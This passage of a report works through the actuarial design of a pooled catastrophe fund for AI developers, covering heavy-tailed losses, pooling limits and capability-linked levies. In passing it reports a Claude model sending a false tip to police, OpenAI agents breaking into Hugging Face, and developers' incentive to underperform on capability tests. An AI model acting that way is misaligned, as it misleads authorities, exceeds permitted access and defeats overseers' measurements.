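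Even for the right incidents, the estimated frequency depends heavily on the period used. At the illustrative one-in-500 chance used earlier, 19 cases a year would imply a covered event every 26 years. But more than half of OpenAI's cases came from two months, and that pace of at least 60 a year would imply a covered event every eight years. Both estimates exclude cases from other developers.

It is also hard to judge how close each incident came to disaster. Two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents are a small sample, but a fund's experts would have to judge something harder, the severity of harm that did not happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents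 as nascent and focused mostly on causes and general patterns.

Fixes also make older incidents a poorer guide to future frequency, as they do with nuclear plants. For example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its October review.

Recent months look safer than they were because some incidents come to light only later. Australia's government did not learn of the June breach until September, and Anthropic's October report included a false tip that a Claude model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. A count made in August would have missed both. At least 47 of the 148 entries in Atherton's list concern events from 2025 or earlier, including the earthquake alerts of 2023. He warns that clusters in the list partly reflect what he chose to research, since he deliberately searched local news from Kosovo, for example. He also told TIME that press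 coverage captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

Insurers correct for such delays by estimating how many claims have arisen but not yet been reported. For instance, if half of a quarter's incidents usually come to light after the quarter ends, they double the latest count. An AI fund could do the same once it knew the usual delay, but disclosure habits are changing too quickly to estimate it reliably. New laws will be of limited help. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union does not require its authorities to publish the serious incidents that companies report to them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure either.

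A fund could require its members to report near misses promptly. The number of reports would then jump in the first year even if AI had become no more dangerous, and the fund would need several years of reports under the same rules to tell a real increase from better reporting.

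## How much could one event cost, and can such losses be pooled?

The size of a levy depends on severity as much as on frequency, and the AI record is an even poorer guide to severity than to frequency. Only two AI-related losses have passed $1 billion, and a catastrophe fund would exist mainly to pay for larger ones. Its designers have to use data from other kinds of disaster, and in many of those a few events account for most of the cost.

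### The Pareto distribution

The standard model for heavy-tailed losses is the *Pareto distribution*. If θ is the smallest cost that counts as a covered event, then

chance that an event costs more than x = (θ ÷ x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Losses ten times as large are 100 times rarer when α is 2, but only ten times rarer when α is 1. The heavy-tailed example in earlier sections, in which 35% of events that reach a given cost also reach twice that cost, has an α of 1.5.

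When α is above 1, the average cost is αθ ÷ (α − 1). As α falls towards 1, the denominator approaches zero and the average grows without limit. The table shows how this raises the fair levy if the smallest covered event costs $1 billion and events happen once in 25 years on average.

| α | Events that reach $10 billion | Fair levy, no payout cap | Cap of $1 trillion per event | Cap of $100 billion | Cap of $20 billion |
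|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million | $78 million |
| 1.5 | 3% | $120 million | $117 million | $112 million | $102 million |
| 1.1 | 8% | $440 million | $240 million | $188 million | $144 million |
| 1 | 10% | None exists | $316 million | $224 million | $160 million |
| 0.65 | 22% | None exists | $1.2 billion | $499 million | $252 million |

There is no finite levy at an α of 1 because the average cost of an event is infinite. Events costing between $1 billion and $10 billion add $2.3 billion to the average. Events costing between $10 billion and $100 billion are a tenth as common but ten times as expensive, so they add another $2.3 billion, as does every tenfold band above them. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

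Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that models with an infinite average often fit real losses better than models with a finite one, even though the world contains a finite amount of money. In practice, an infinite average means that the average of past losses never settles down, because sooner or later a new record pushes it up again. Analysts can impose an upper limit on losses, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary with the method or mislead. When α is 1.5, lowering the limit from $1 trillion to $20 billion cuts the levy by about an eighth. When α is 0.65, the same change cuts it by nearly four-fifths, so the levy depends largely on the chosen limit.

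### Why a few events cannot fix α

Analysts usually estimate α by a method called *peaks over threshold*. They choose a high threshold, discard every loss below it, and fit a curve to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. A theorem in extreme value theory justifies the curve: above a high enough threshold, the excesses from a wide range of loss patterns approach a single family of shapes, the generalised Pareto distributions. A quicker method, based on the Hill estimator, is

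α ≈ 1 ÷ average of ln(loss ÷ threshold)

Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and the data are the only two AI losses above it, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement and the $6.3 billion Binance theft. The logarithms are 0.41 and 1.84, their average is 1.12, and α is 0.89, which would imply an infinite average loss. But the 95% confidence range for α runs from 0.11 to 2.5, which covers every row of the table above, and a copyright dispute and a theft may not follow the same pattern.

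More events narrow the range slowly. If ten events gave an estimate of 1.5, the range would be about 0.7 to 2.6. Ruling out an infinite average would take about 30 events with that estimate, or about 750 years at one event every 25 years.

Lowering the threshold adds data, but it also lets ordinary losses influence an estimate meant to describe extraordinary ones. Chen and Wang suggest, as a rough guide, using the largest 1% to 5% of losses, so 30 tail events would require a record of 600 to 3,000 losses. Even very large records can leave it unclear whether α is below 1. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) describes a study of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures. The study's estimate of α was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant in only two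 of those six.

### What comparable disasters cost

Since AI has no such record, the best available evidence on α comes from other hazards. Chen and Wang collect published estimates:

| Type of loss | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Windstorms | About 0.7 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
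| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Swiss regulator's defaults for major damage insurance | 1 to 2 |

The sizes of wars and the death tolls of pandemics also fit a model with an infinite average. Cyber incidents and nuclear accidents are probably the most similar to an AI disaster, and estimates of α for both are well below 1. At an α of 0.65, 64% of events that reach a given cost also reach twice that cost.

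The list is biased toward heavy tails, since Chen and Wang assembled most of it to show that infinite averages are common. Chen and colleagues also point out that nobody can be sure a real dataset has an infinite average, only that such a model fits it better. A careful fund would still treat an α below 1 as a serious possibility.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. In 2015, Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge estimated that a malware attack that blacked out 15 American states would cost the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario, but that insurers would pay only $21 billion to $71 billion. This gap matters to a fund because its rules must state whether it pays for a shop's lost sales during a blackout or only for the transformers that burned out.

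The indirect losses can be many times the direct ones. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. Insurers could make the slowdown worse by withdrawing cover, as they did after September 11, when the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. For the worst cases, Trout and colleagues use the health losses from COVID-19 as a benchmark. In 2020, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers valued those losses in the United States alone at about $8.5 trillion.

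A fund could not realistically save that much. Trout and colleagues put the limit for private markets at $50 billion, and α determines how often an event would exceed it. Among events that cost at least $1 billion, about one in 350 would exceed $50 billion if α were 1.5, and one in 13 would if α were 0.65.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Someone has to work out which AI disasters would cause $50 billion in losses, and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks insurers could do so before any of them happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy an exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. Under that programme, which Congress created in 2002, the government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorism.

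Each year, the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. It gives the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of building affected. Each insurer adds up the losses on its own policies and splits them between itself, other insurers and the government. A contractor combines the estimates so that the Treasury sees totals rather than each company's figures.

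All but the smallest insurers have had to participate since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, nearly five times the threshold Trout and colleagues set.

An AI version would replace the hijacked plane with, say, a model that helps someone spread a pathogen. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers already know how to price much of the resulting loss, since treating a hospital full of patients costs the same whether or not AI helped make them ill. They also expect underwriting to discourage exaggeration, because vague disaster scenarios are hard to price.

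The theory behind the proposal, set out in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past losses leaves out the last two groups. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and underwriters can then estimate its cost and probability. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of the people who price them, and working on several kinds of risk at once.

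The most useful product for a pooled reserve would be a set of cost estimates for specific disasters. If insurers agreed that a week without a major AI provider would cost $15 billion and a regional blackout $200 billion, a fund could choose its payout cap knowing which disasters it would cover in full. It would also learn which harms existing policies don't cover.

The probabilities are the weak point. In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and the levy depends on both. Suppose a fund has three scenarios, costing $5 billion, $20 billion and $240 billion, with yearly chances of 2%, 1% and 0.1%. The fair annual levy is $540 million. If the true chance of the largest is 1%, the fair levy is $2.7 billion, and a more careful estimate of the $240 billion would not reveal the error. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate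 probabilities too, but they would be guessing much as other experts do.

Nobody has been able to check the terrorism estimates against a real loss either. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in a comment to the Treasury, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), that the government has not certified any terrorist attack under the programme since it began. Insurers also estimate only what their own policies would pay, so as they add AI exclusions, their estimate for an AI disaster could fall while the harm to victims stayed the same. An AI exercise would therefore need to collect estimates of total losses as well as insured ones.

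A few dozen scenarios would not determine α, because the spread of costs would reflect which scenarios the Treasury chose to write. Even so, the exercise is inexpensive, and a fund with no loss history would be better off with priced scenarios.

### When pooling fails

Pooling saves money when members' disasters are at least partly independent. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. Without pooling, each would need $20 billion in reserve, or $100 billion in total. If the disasters are independent, the chance of two or more in one year is about 0.1%, so a shared $20 billion would cover every claim in 99.9% of years.

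If all five disasters instead have the same cause, such as a flaw in software that every developer uses, they happen together and cost $100 billion. The chance of this is still 1% a year, so sharing a reserve saves nothing. Even if only a fifth of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, the chance of five disasters at once is 0.2% a year, compared with one in ten billion if the risks were independent.

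Cyber insurers already struggle to pool losses that hit many customers at once. FDD blames this problem for much of the market's failure to grow, noting that three operating systems dominate desktop computers and three companies dominate cloud infrastructure. One flaw can therefore produce claims from all of an insurer's customers. Reinsurers cannot spread the risk any better, because the insurers they cover all have customers who use the same systems. AI models that find software flaws could make such events faster and larger.

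A fund for AI developers would face only part of the cyber market's problem, because a defect in one company's model might not appear in another's. But developers may rent computing power from the same cloud companies, use the same open-source code and train their models in similar ways. An attacker who finds a way around one model's safeguards may well try it on the rest.

Leung and colleagues use six conditions for insurability. The two that matter most here are that losses must be independent and that the largest possible loss must have a limit. A payout cap would meet the second condition but would not make losses more independent.

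### Independent losses can be unsafe to share

Pooling independent losses does not necessarily reduce risk when their average is infinite. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that sharing independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or less raises each member's chance of owing more than any given amount above the smallest possible loss.

Suppose two developers each cause one disaster, with costs that follow a Pareto distribution starting at $1 billion and an α of 1. A developer that pays only for its own disaster has a 10% chance of owing more than $10 billion. If the two split the total equally, each has an 11.5% chance of owing more than $10 billion, which happens when the two disasters together cost more than $20 billion.

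| A developer owes more than | Paying alone | Splitting both disasters equally | Splitting, with each disaster's cost capped at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| $5 billion | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| $15 billion | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.8% |

When two developers share losses equally, each pays half of its own disaster and half of the other's, so it pays less per disaster but is exposed to two developers' disasters instead of one. With ordinary losses, the smaller payments matter more, and sharing lowers each developer's chance of a very large bill. When α is below 1, enormous losses are common enough that the extra exposure matters more, and sharing raises that chance. For very large amounts, sharing among n members multiplies each member's chance of owing more than a given sum by roughly n^(1 − α). With five members, the multiplier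 is 0.45 at an α of 1.5, so sharing cuts the chance by more than half. At an α of 0.65 it is 1.76, so sharing raises the chance by about three-quarters.

The theorem also covers disasters that may never happen. Correlation between members' losses does not remove the penalty for sharing, either. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) studies losses that equal a common shock multiplied by a factor specific to each member. The shock might be the seriousness of a flaw in shared software, and the other factor how heavily each company relied on it. The paper proves that if the common shock has a heavy enough tail, the penalty remains however the members' own factors behave.

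Boonen and Chiu (2026) note in *Peer-to-peer risk-sharing schemes with heterogeneity and infinite-mean losses* that the discouraging results apply to a specific class of rules for dividing losses among members, and they examine a broader class.

The theorem describes how pooling affects members, but victims have different interests. Suppose two developers can each pay at most $10 billion, and their disasters cost $18 billion and $1.5 billion. If each pays alone, victims receive $11.5 billion. If they share, victims receive the full $19.5 billion. With disasters of $30 billion and $2 billion, sharing raises the total paid from $12 billion to $20 billion but bankrupts both companies instead of one. Victims as a group never receive less from this kind of pool, because one developer's spare money can go to the other's victims. Because sharing can bankrupt a developer that would have survived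 alone, developers have a reason to resist a pool without limits even when the public would gain from it.

### What a payout cap restores

A cap makes the average cost finite, which removes the worst of the problem for members. With a $20 billion cap on each disaster, a developer that shares losses has a 0.8% chance of owing more than $15 billion, compared with 6.7% if it pays alone (last column of the table above). Its chance of owing the full $20 billion falls from 5% to 0.25%, because both disasters would have to reach the cap.

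Even with a cap, the penalty remains for amounts well below it, as Chen and colleagues show in their later study. The last two columns of the table are identical up to $10 billion. With five equal members and a $20 billion cap, sharing would still raise each member's chance of owing any amount up to $4 billion. A developer that could not survive a $3 billion bill would therefore have little reason to join, while one that could easily pay $4 billion but not $20 billion would have good reason to.

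Pooling can also fail when there are too few members. Chen and Wang describe a "nondiversification trap", in which insurers would gain from sharing capped losses among many members but lose from sharing them among a few, so no insurer starts. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which may be too few for pooling to benefit them. Chen and colleagues find that companies whose losses have an infinite average gain nothing by trading them with each other, but that both sides can gain if outside investors with a greater tolerance for risk take on the losses. This supports including catastrophe bonds in the fund's financing.

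A cap also makes the levy much less sensitive to α. With a $20 billion cap, the fair levy in the first table ranges from $78 million to $252 million, a factor of about three, compared with $80 million to infinity without a cap. An AI fund that cannot estimate α can therefore still set a levy if it caps its payouts and someone else, perhaps the company at fault or the government, is responsible for the rest.

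### Harms that no payment can repair

No cap or backstop could cover some disasters. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the AI catastrophe bond proposal, calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview. They include human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue; a disaster that stops the courts from working; and one too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil's example of the last is the death of a million people, which would come to $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. As he understands it, insurance policies reach about $10 billion at most.

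If a company will never pay for its worst possible disaster, ordinary damages give it too little reason to prevent one. Weil proposes charging the company for that risk when a smaller accident happens. If an AI system caused a modest harm that the company could pay for, but that could easily have been much worse, the court would award the victim normal compensation plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the disaster that did not happen.

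In his example, the odds that the system would kill a million people were 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it would wipe out humanity were 1 in a million. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Courts would spread that $81 billion over all the expected cases in which damages could be paid. They would assign more of it to cases where preventing the smaller harm would also have helped to prevent the catastrophe. If ten cases were expected and the total were split evenly, each would carry $8.1 billion.

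American courts cannot do this now, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Juries would also have to judge probabilities of one in a million while the two sides' experts disagree. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the damages it expects. That works if juries' errors cancel out, but there is no record of catastrophes to check this against.

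The money would go to the people who sued, so it would not build up a reserve. A pooled reserve should probably not cover the penalty, because every member would then share the penalty for one member's recklessness, and it would deter much less. But a developer paying alone might not be able to afford $8.1 billion, let alone several such awards, and Weil's scheme deters only companies that have enough to lose.

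## What changes when frequency rises with capability?

The calculations so far treat the frequency of disasters as constant. That suits hazards that change slowly, but AI systems gain new abilities every few months and more people use them each year. The frequency of covered events could rise considerably while a fund is still building its balance.

### A frequency that grows

The simplest model of a rising frequency is steady percentage growth:

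λ(t) = λ₀ × exp(gt)

Here λ₀ is the frequency when the fund opens, t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. If the frequency doubles every two years, g is ln 2 ÷ 2, or 0.347. Adding up the frequency over the first t years gives

expected events by year t = (λ₀ ÷ g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Events still arrive at random, and the chance of none by year t is exp(−expected events).

Suppose the frequency in the running example starts at 0.04 events a year, or one in 25 years, and doubles every two years. After ten years it has doubled five times, to 1.28 a year. The formula gives 0.115 × 31, or 3.6 expected events over the decade, compared with 0.4 at a constant frequency. At $20 billion each, the expected cost is about $72 billion instead of $8 billion.

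| Year | Frequency | Fair levy at that point | Expected events so far | Chance of at least one so far | Same chance at a constant 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | $0.8 billion a year | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.08 | $1.6 billion | 0.1 | 11% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.16 | $3.2 billion | 0.3 | 29% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.32 | $6.4 billion | 0.8 | 55% | 21% |
| 8 | 0.64 | $12.8 billion | 1.7 | 82% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.28 | $25.6 billion | 3.6 | 97% | 33% |

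A fund that kept charging $0.8 billion a year would collect $8 billion over the decade, a ninth of its expected costs. If the levy rose exactly in step with the frequency, the fund would save $20 billion in 6.5 years instead of 25, but the chance that an event came first would still be 63%, because events would also tend to come sooner.

The two-year doubling is an assumption that nobody has the data to confirm. A fund also could not extrapolate it for long, because after 20 years it would give 41 disasters a year, and governments would surely have stepped in well before then.

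### What replaces "once in 25 years"

In the growing example, the event rate is once in 25 years only on the day the fund opens. The average wait for the first event is 5.5 years, and the median is 5.6 years.

Hydrologists have had the same problem with rivers. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., 2008) argued that water planners should stop assuming river flows vary within a fixed range, because climate change had undermined that assumption. If the range is moving, a "100-year flood" estimated from old records may come much more often than once in 100 years.

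Some hydrologists kept the return period but redefined it. One definition is the average wait until the next event, which is 5.5 years in the example. Another is the period over which the expected number of events is one, which is 6.5 years. Both definitions are mathematically sound, but their values depend on the year in which the count starts.

Rootzén and Katz (2013) proposed replacing return periods with a *design life level*. An engineer chooses a period, such as 2027 to 2076, and an acceptable chance of failure over the whole period, such as 5%. The design life level is the water height that has a 5% chance of being exceeded during those years.

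A fund could set its target the same way. For a 95% chance of lasting the first ten years, not counting levies, the fund in the growing example would need $140 billion, enough to pay for seven events. At a constant frequency it would need $40 billion. For a 99.5% chance, it would need $180 billion if frequency grows and $60 billion if it stays constant.

Rootzén and Katz also suggest limiting the risk in the worst year of the period. When incident frequency rises, that is the last year. A 99.5% standard applied one year at a time would require $20 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the tenth.

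### Why past events give an estimate that is too low

Insurers usually estimate frequency from recent claims. When the frequency is growing, the average over the last w years is always lower than the current figure, by a ratio of

(1 − exp(−gw)) ÷ (gw)

If frequency doubles every two years and the fund estimates it from a five-year average, the estimate is 0.475 times the true frequency. At year ten the fund would estimate 0.61 events a year when the real figure was 1.28, and would set a levy of $12.2 billion instead of $25.6 billion. Frequency would keep rising while the fund charged that levy over the following year, so the levy would cover only 40% of that year's expected claims. If claims also took a year to show up in the data, it would cover 28%.

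A shorter average is more up to date but contains fewer events, so chance affects it more:

| Period averaged | Estimate as a share of the true frequency in year ten | Expected events in that period | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 85% | 1.1 | 96% |
| Last 3 years | 62% | 2.4 | 65% |
| Last 5 years | 48% | 3.0 | 57% |
| Last 10 years | 28% | 3.6 | 53% |

If a fund's managers knew the growth rate, they could correct for the lag by dividing the five-year average by 0.475. Actuaries routinely make similar adjustments for trends they can measure, such as rising repair costs, but the growth rate of AI disasters is as uncertain as their frequency. Trout and colleagues think the lag rules out the usual way of entering a new insurance market, which is to offer a little cover and expand it as loss data improve. They expect AI to change faster than the data can accumulate.

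### How many events reveal a doubling?

Suppose a fund knows the old frequency exactly and wants to test whether it has doubled. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The test then has to run long enough to expect about nine events at the old frequency, or about 18 if the frequency has doubled. If the old frequency is one event in 25 years, that takes about 225 years.

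If the fund has to estimate the old frequency as well, it needs about 18 events before the change and 36 after it. In the example where frequency grows, the fund would not see 18 events until the fifteenth year. By then the frequency would have doubled seven times and the bill would have reached about $360 billion.

Five initial years without a disaster would only slightly favour a constant frequency over a rising one. The chance of such a record is 82% if the frequency stays at 0.04 a year and 58% if it starts there and doubles every two years.

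Near misses happen often enough for a fund to track changes in their rate. If there were 20 a year, a fund that knew this rate could detect a doubling in under six months. But a more capable agent may also be more likely to turn a near miss into a disaster, so covered events could become more frequent while the number of near misses stayed level.

### Linking frequency to capability

A fund that cannot wait for events has to forecast the growth rate from something it can measure now. One place to start is

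frequency of covered events = amount of use × covered events per unit of use

Use is growing quickly, with business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupling in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If use quadruples every year, covered events per unit of use must fall by 65% a year for their frequency to double only every two years. Everyday incidents per unit of use have probably fallen, judging by the index of incidents and use, but that is weak evidence about catastrophes. An agent that can do only an hour's work unaided cannot carry out an attack that would take a skilled team months, however many people use it, but an agent that can do months of work might.

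This suggests tying frequency to a measure of capability:

λ = λ₀ × (H ÷ H₀)^β

H is the length of task that agents can complete, H₀ is its value when the fund opens, and β is an exponent for how strongly frequency responds to H. In this simple version, β also includes the effect of growing use. The doubling time of frequency equals the doubling time of H divided by β. If H doubles every four months and frequency doubles every 24 months, β is 1/6.

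The best-known measure of H comes from METR, which times human experts on a set of tasks and then tests AI agents on the same tasks. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than the humans did.

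METR originally found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

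Nobody knows the exponent, and almost everything depends on it:

| Exponent β | Frequency doubles every | Fair levy after 5 years | Fair levy after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | $0.8 billion a year | $0.8 billion a year |
| 1/12 | 4 years | $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1/6 | 2 years | $4.5 billion | $25.6 billion |
| 1/4 | 16 months | $10.8 billion | $145 billion |
| 1/3 | 1 year | $25.6 billion | $819 billion |

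The table assumes that task length doubles every four months. An exponent of 1 would mean 43 million disasters per year after a decade, so either the exponent is well below 1 or the relationship breaks down as capability grows.

The only available growth figures are for everyday incidents, which roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025. Because task lengths doubled every four to seven months, this implies an exponent between 1/3 and 7/12, higher than the 1/6 in the example. But everyday incidents are a poor guide to catastrophes. A fund could learn more by comparing task length with serious near misses, once it had several years of consistent reports.

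Errors in the capability trend matter too, even if the exponent is right. With a β of 1/6, the levy after ten years is $5.8 billion a year if task length doubles every seven months, $25.6 billion if it doubles every four months and $37.6 billion if it doubles every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. No variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for a fund, because the formula uses the ratio H ÷ H₀, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out. Even so, cutting the doubling time by 10%, from four months to 3.6, raises the ten-year levy by almost half.

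A fixed exponent also assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An exponent fitted to earlier, easier gains could be too low for later ones.

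Other measures of capability grow at different speeds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. He relies partly on internal data from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If incident frequency doubles every two years, the exponent for that measure is about 0.29. But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a levy tied to it could rise by only another 25%, even if agents learned to complete tasks lasting months.

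The growth rate itself may be increasing. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's own benchmark index (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the speed-up were real, lasted and made disaster frequency grow faster by the same factor, frequency would double about every 13 months instead of every 24, and the fair levy after five years would be $21.5 billion a year instead of $4.5 billion.

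### The case for a falling frequency

Developers also learn from failures, and software engineers have modelled how that reduces risk. In the *reliability-growth model* that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979, a program starts with a limited number of faults. Each failure reveals one and engineers fix it, so later failures come less often:

expected failures by time t = a × (1 − exp(−bt))

Here a is the total number of faults and b is the rate at which each one shows up. The failure rate is ab × exp(−bt), which is the earlier growth formula with a negative growth rate.

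If frequency instead starts at 0.04 events a year and halves every five years, the expected number of events over all future time is 0.29. There is a 75% chance that the fund never pays anything, and the expected total cost of all the disasters it will ever face is $5.8 billion.

Some evidence supports this view. Trout and colleagues report steady gains in honesty and harmlessness across generations of frontier models. OpenAI says the time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, growing much faster after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Near misses at American nuclear plants also fell after the repairs that followed Three Mile Island.

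But the model fits a finished program better than a frontier AI system. Developers release new models every few months, and each can bring new faults along with new abilities. Suppose each year's model doubles the frequency of disasters, and fixes then cut it by 29%. The frequency still doubles every two years, and fixes would have to halve it every year to keep it level. Trout and colleagues also find that capability has been improving faster than reliability, meaning consistency and predictability, and that the worst incidents have become more serious.

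The model also assumes that engineers can find faults by studying failures, but a fund cannot wait for several catastrophes to expose them. Attackers also look for new faults as old ones disappear. Incident frequency may fall, and a fund should cut its levy if near misses decline for several years, but it would be risky to base the opening levy on that decline.

### Rules for adjusting the levy

*Scheduled re-rating* changes the levy at fixed intervals. Even if the fund measured the current frequency perfectly at each review, it would undercharge between reviews:

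| Rule, if frequency doubles every two years | Share of ten years' expected cost collected |
|---|---|
| Never change the levy | 11% |
| Reset to the current frequency every five years | 37% |
| Reset every two years | 69% |
| Reset every year | 84% |
| Reset every year from a five-year trailing average | 40% |

The trailing-average row assumes that the frequency was already growing at the same pace before the fund opened. The levy could instead be set at each review using the average frequency forecast for the coming period, not the current frequency. A constant levy of $7.2 billion a year would cover the decade's expected cost if the growth forecast is right. It would also build the first $20 billion in 2.8 years, with a 17% chance that an event happens before then.

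*Re-rating after events* is easy to defend politically, but it reacts too late. Suppose a fund starts with an estimate of one event in 25 years and treats it as if it had observed one event in 25 years. In the growing example, the first event has a 50% chance of coming by year 5.6. If it comes at that point, the fund counts two events in 30.6 years, including the one from its initial estimate, and raises its levy to $1.3 billion a year when the fair levy is $5.6 billion. Members would also face the increase just after the fund had paid out.

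A *capability threshold* raises the levy when models pass an agreed test. With an exponent of 1/6, the levy would double each time task length grew 64-fold, for example from one working week to 64 weeks. With an exponent of 1/3, it would double with each eightfold increase. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use performance test results as a partial substitute for claims data, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins.

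This rule can raise the levy before any disaster, unlike the other two. A levy tied to the virology test in the 2025 forecasting study of epidemics would have risen on the day a model passed the test, which happened years before most of the experts in the study expected.

But thresholds depend on tests that keep working. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Developers would also have a reason to score badly if high scores raised their bills, so an outside body would have to run the tests.

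A *loading for uncertainty* is a margin added because growth might be faster than expected. Suppose the designers think the frequency is equally likely to stay constant or to double every two years. The expected cost over ten years is the average of $8 billion and $72 billion, or about $40 billion. The middle growth rate, a doubling every four years, would give $21.5 billion. The loading is the difference, which is large because fast growth adds far more cost than slow growth saves. If the frequency turned out to be constant, members would have paid five times the expected cost and would probably want refunds, as American bankers did when their insurance fund had few failures to pay for.

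A workable design would probably combine these rules, using capability tests to raise the levy early and near misses to correct it each year. The rules need to be in place from the start because governments change a levy slowly once losses have begun, as they did with two public funds.

### California's wildfire fund

California created its Wildfire Fund in July 2019. When a power company's equipment starts a fire, the company pays the first $1 billion of claims in a year and the fund reimburses the rest. Three companies take part. The law gave the fund about $21 billion of capacity, partly from the companies' shareholders and partly from a surcharge on customers' bills that raises about $900 million a year until 2036.

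The fund's finances looked comfortable in its first five years. By mid-2026 it had paid only $1.13 billion, for two fires caused by Pacific Gas & Electric, according to the draft annual report prepared for its overseer, the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026).

Then, on January 7, 2025, the Eaton fire destroyed 9,400 buildings near Los Angeles. The leading theory is that idle Southern California Edison power lines became live and started it. Estimates of the insured losses from Eaton alone range from $7 billion to $22.8 billion. The fund could pay less than that, since two insurers settled their claims at an average of 55 cents on the dollar, or more, since many residents are also suing for losses that insurance did not cover. In May 2026, its chief financial officer told the council that the fire could empty the fund.

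In September 2025, eight months after the fire, the state passed SB 254, which reserved the original fund for fires that had already started and created a second account of up to $18 billion for later ones. Customers would pay $9 billion through surcharges from 2036 to 2045, and the companies would pay $5.1 billion between 2029 and 2045. The companies would pay a further $3.9 billion only if the account looked likely to run out.

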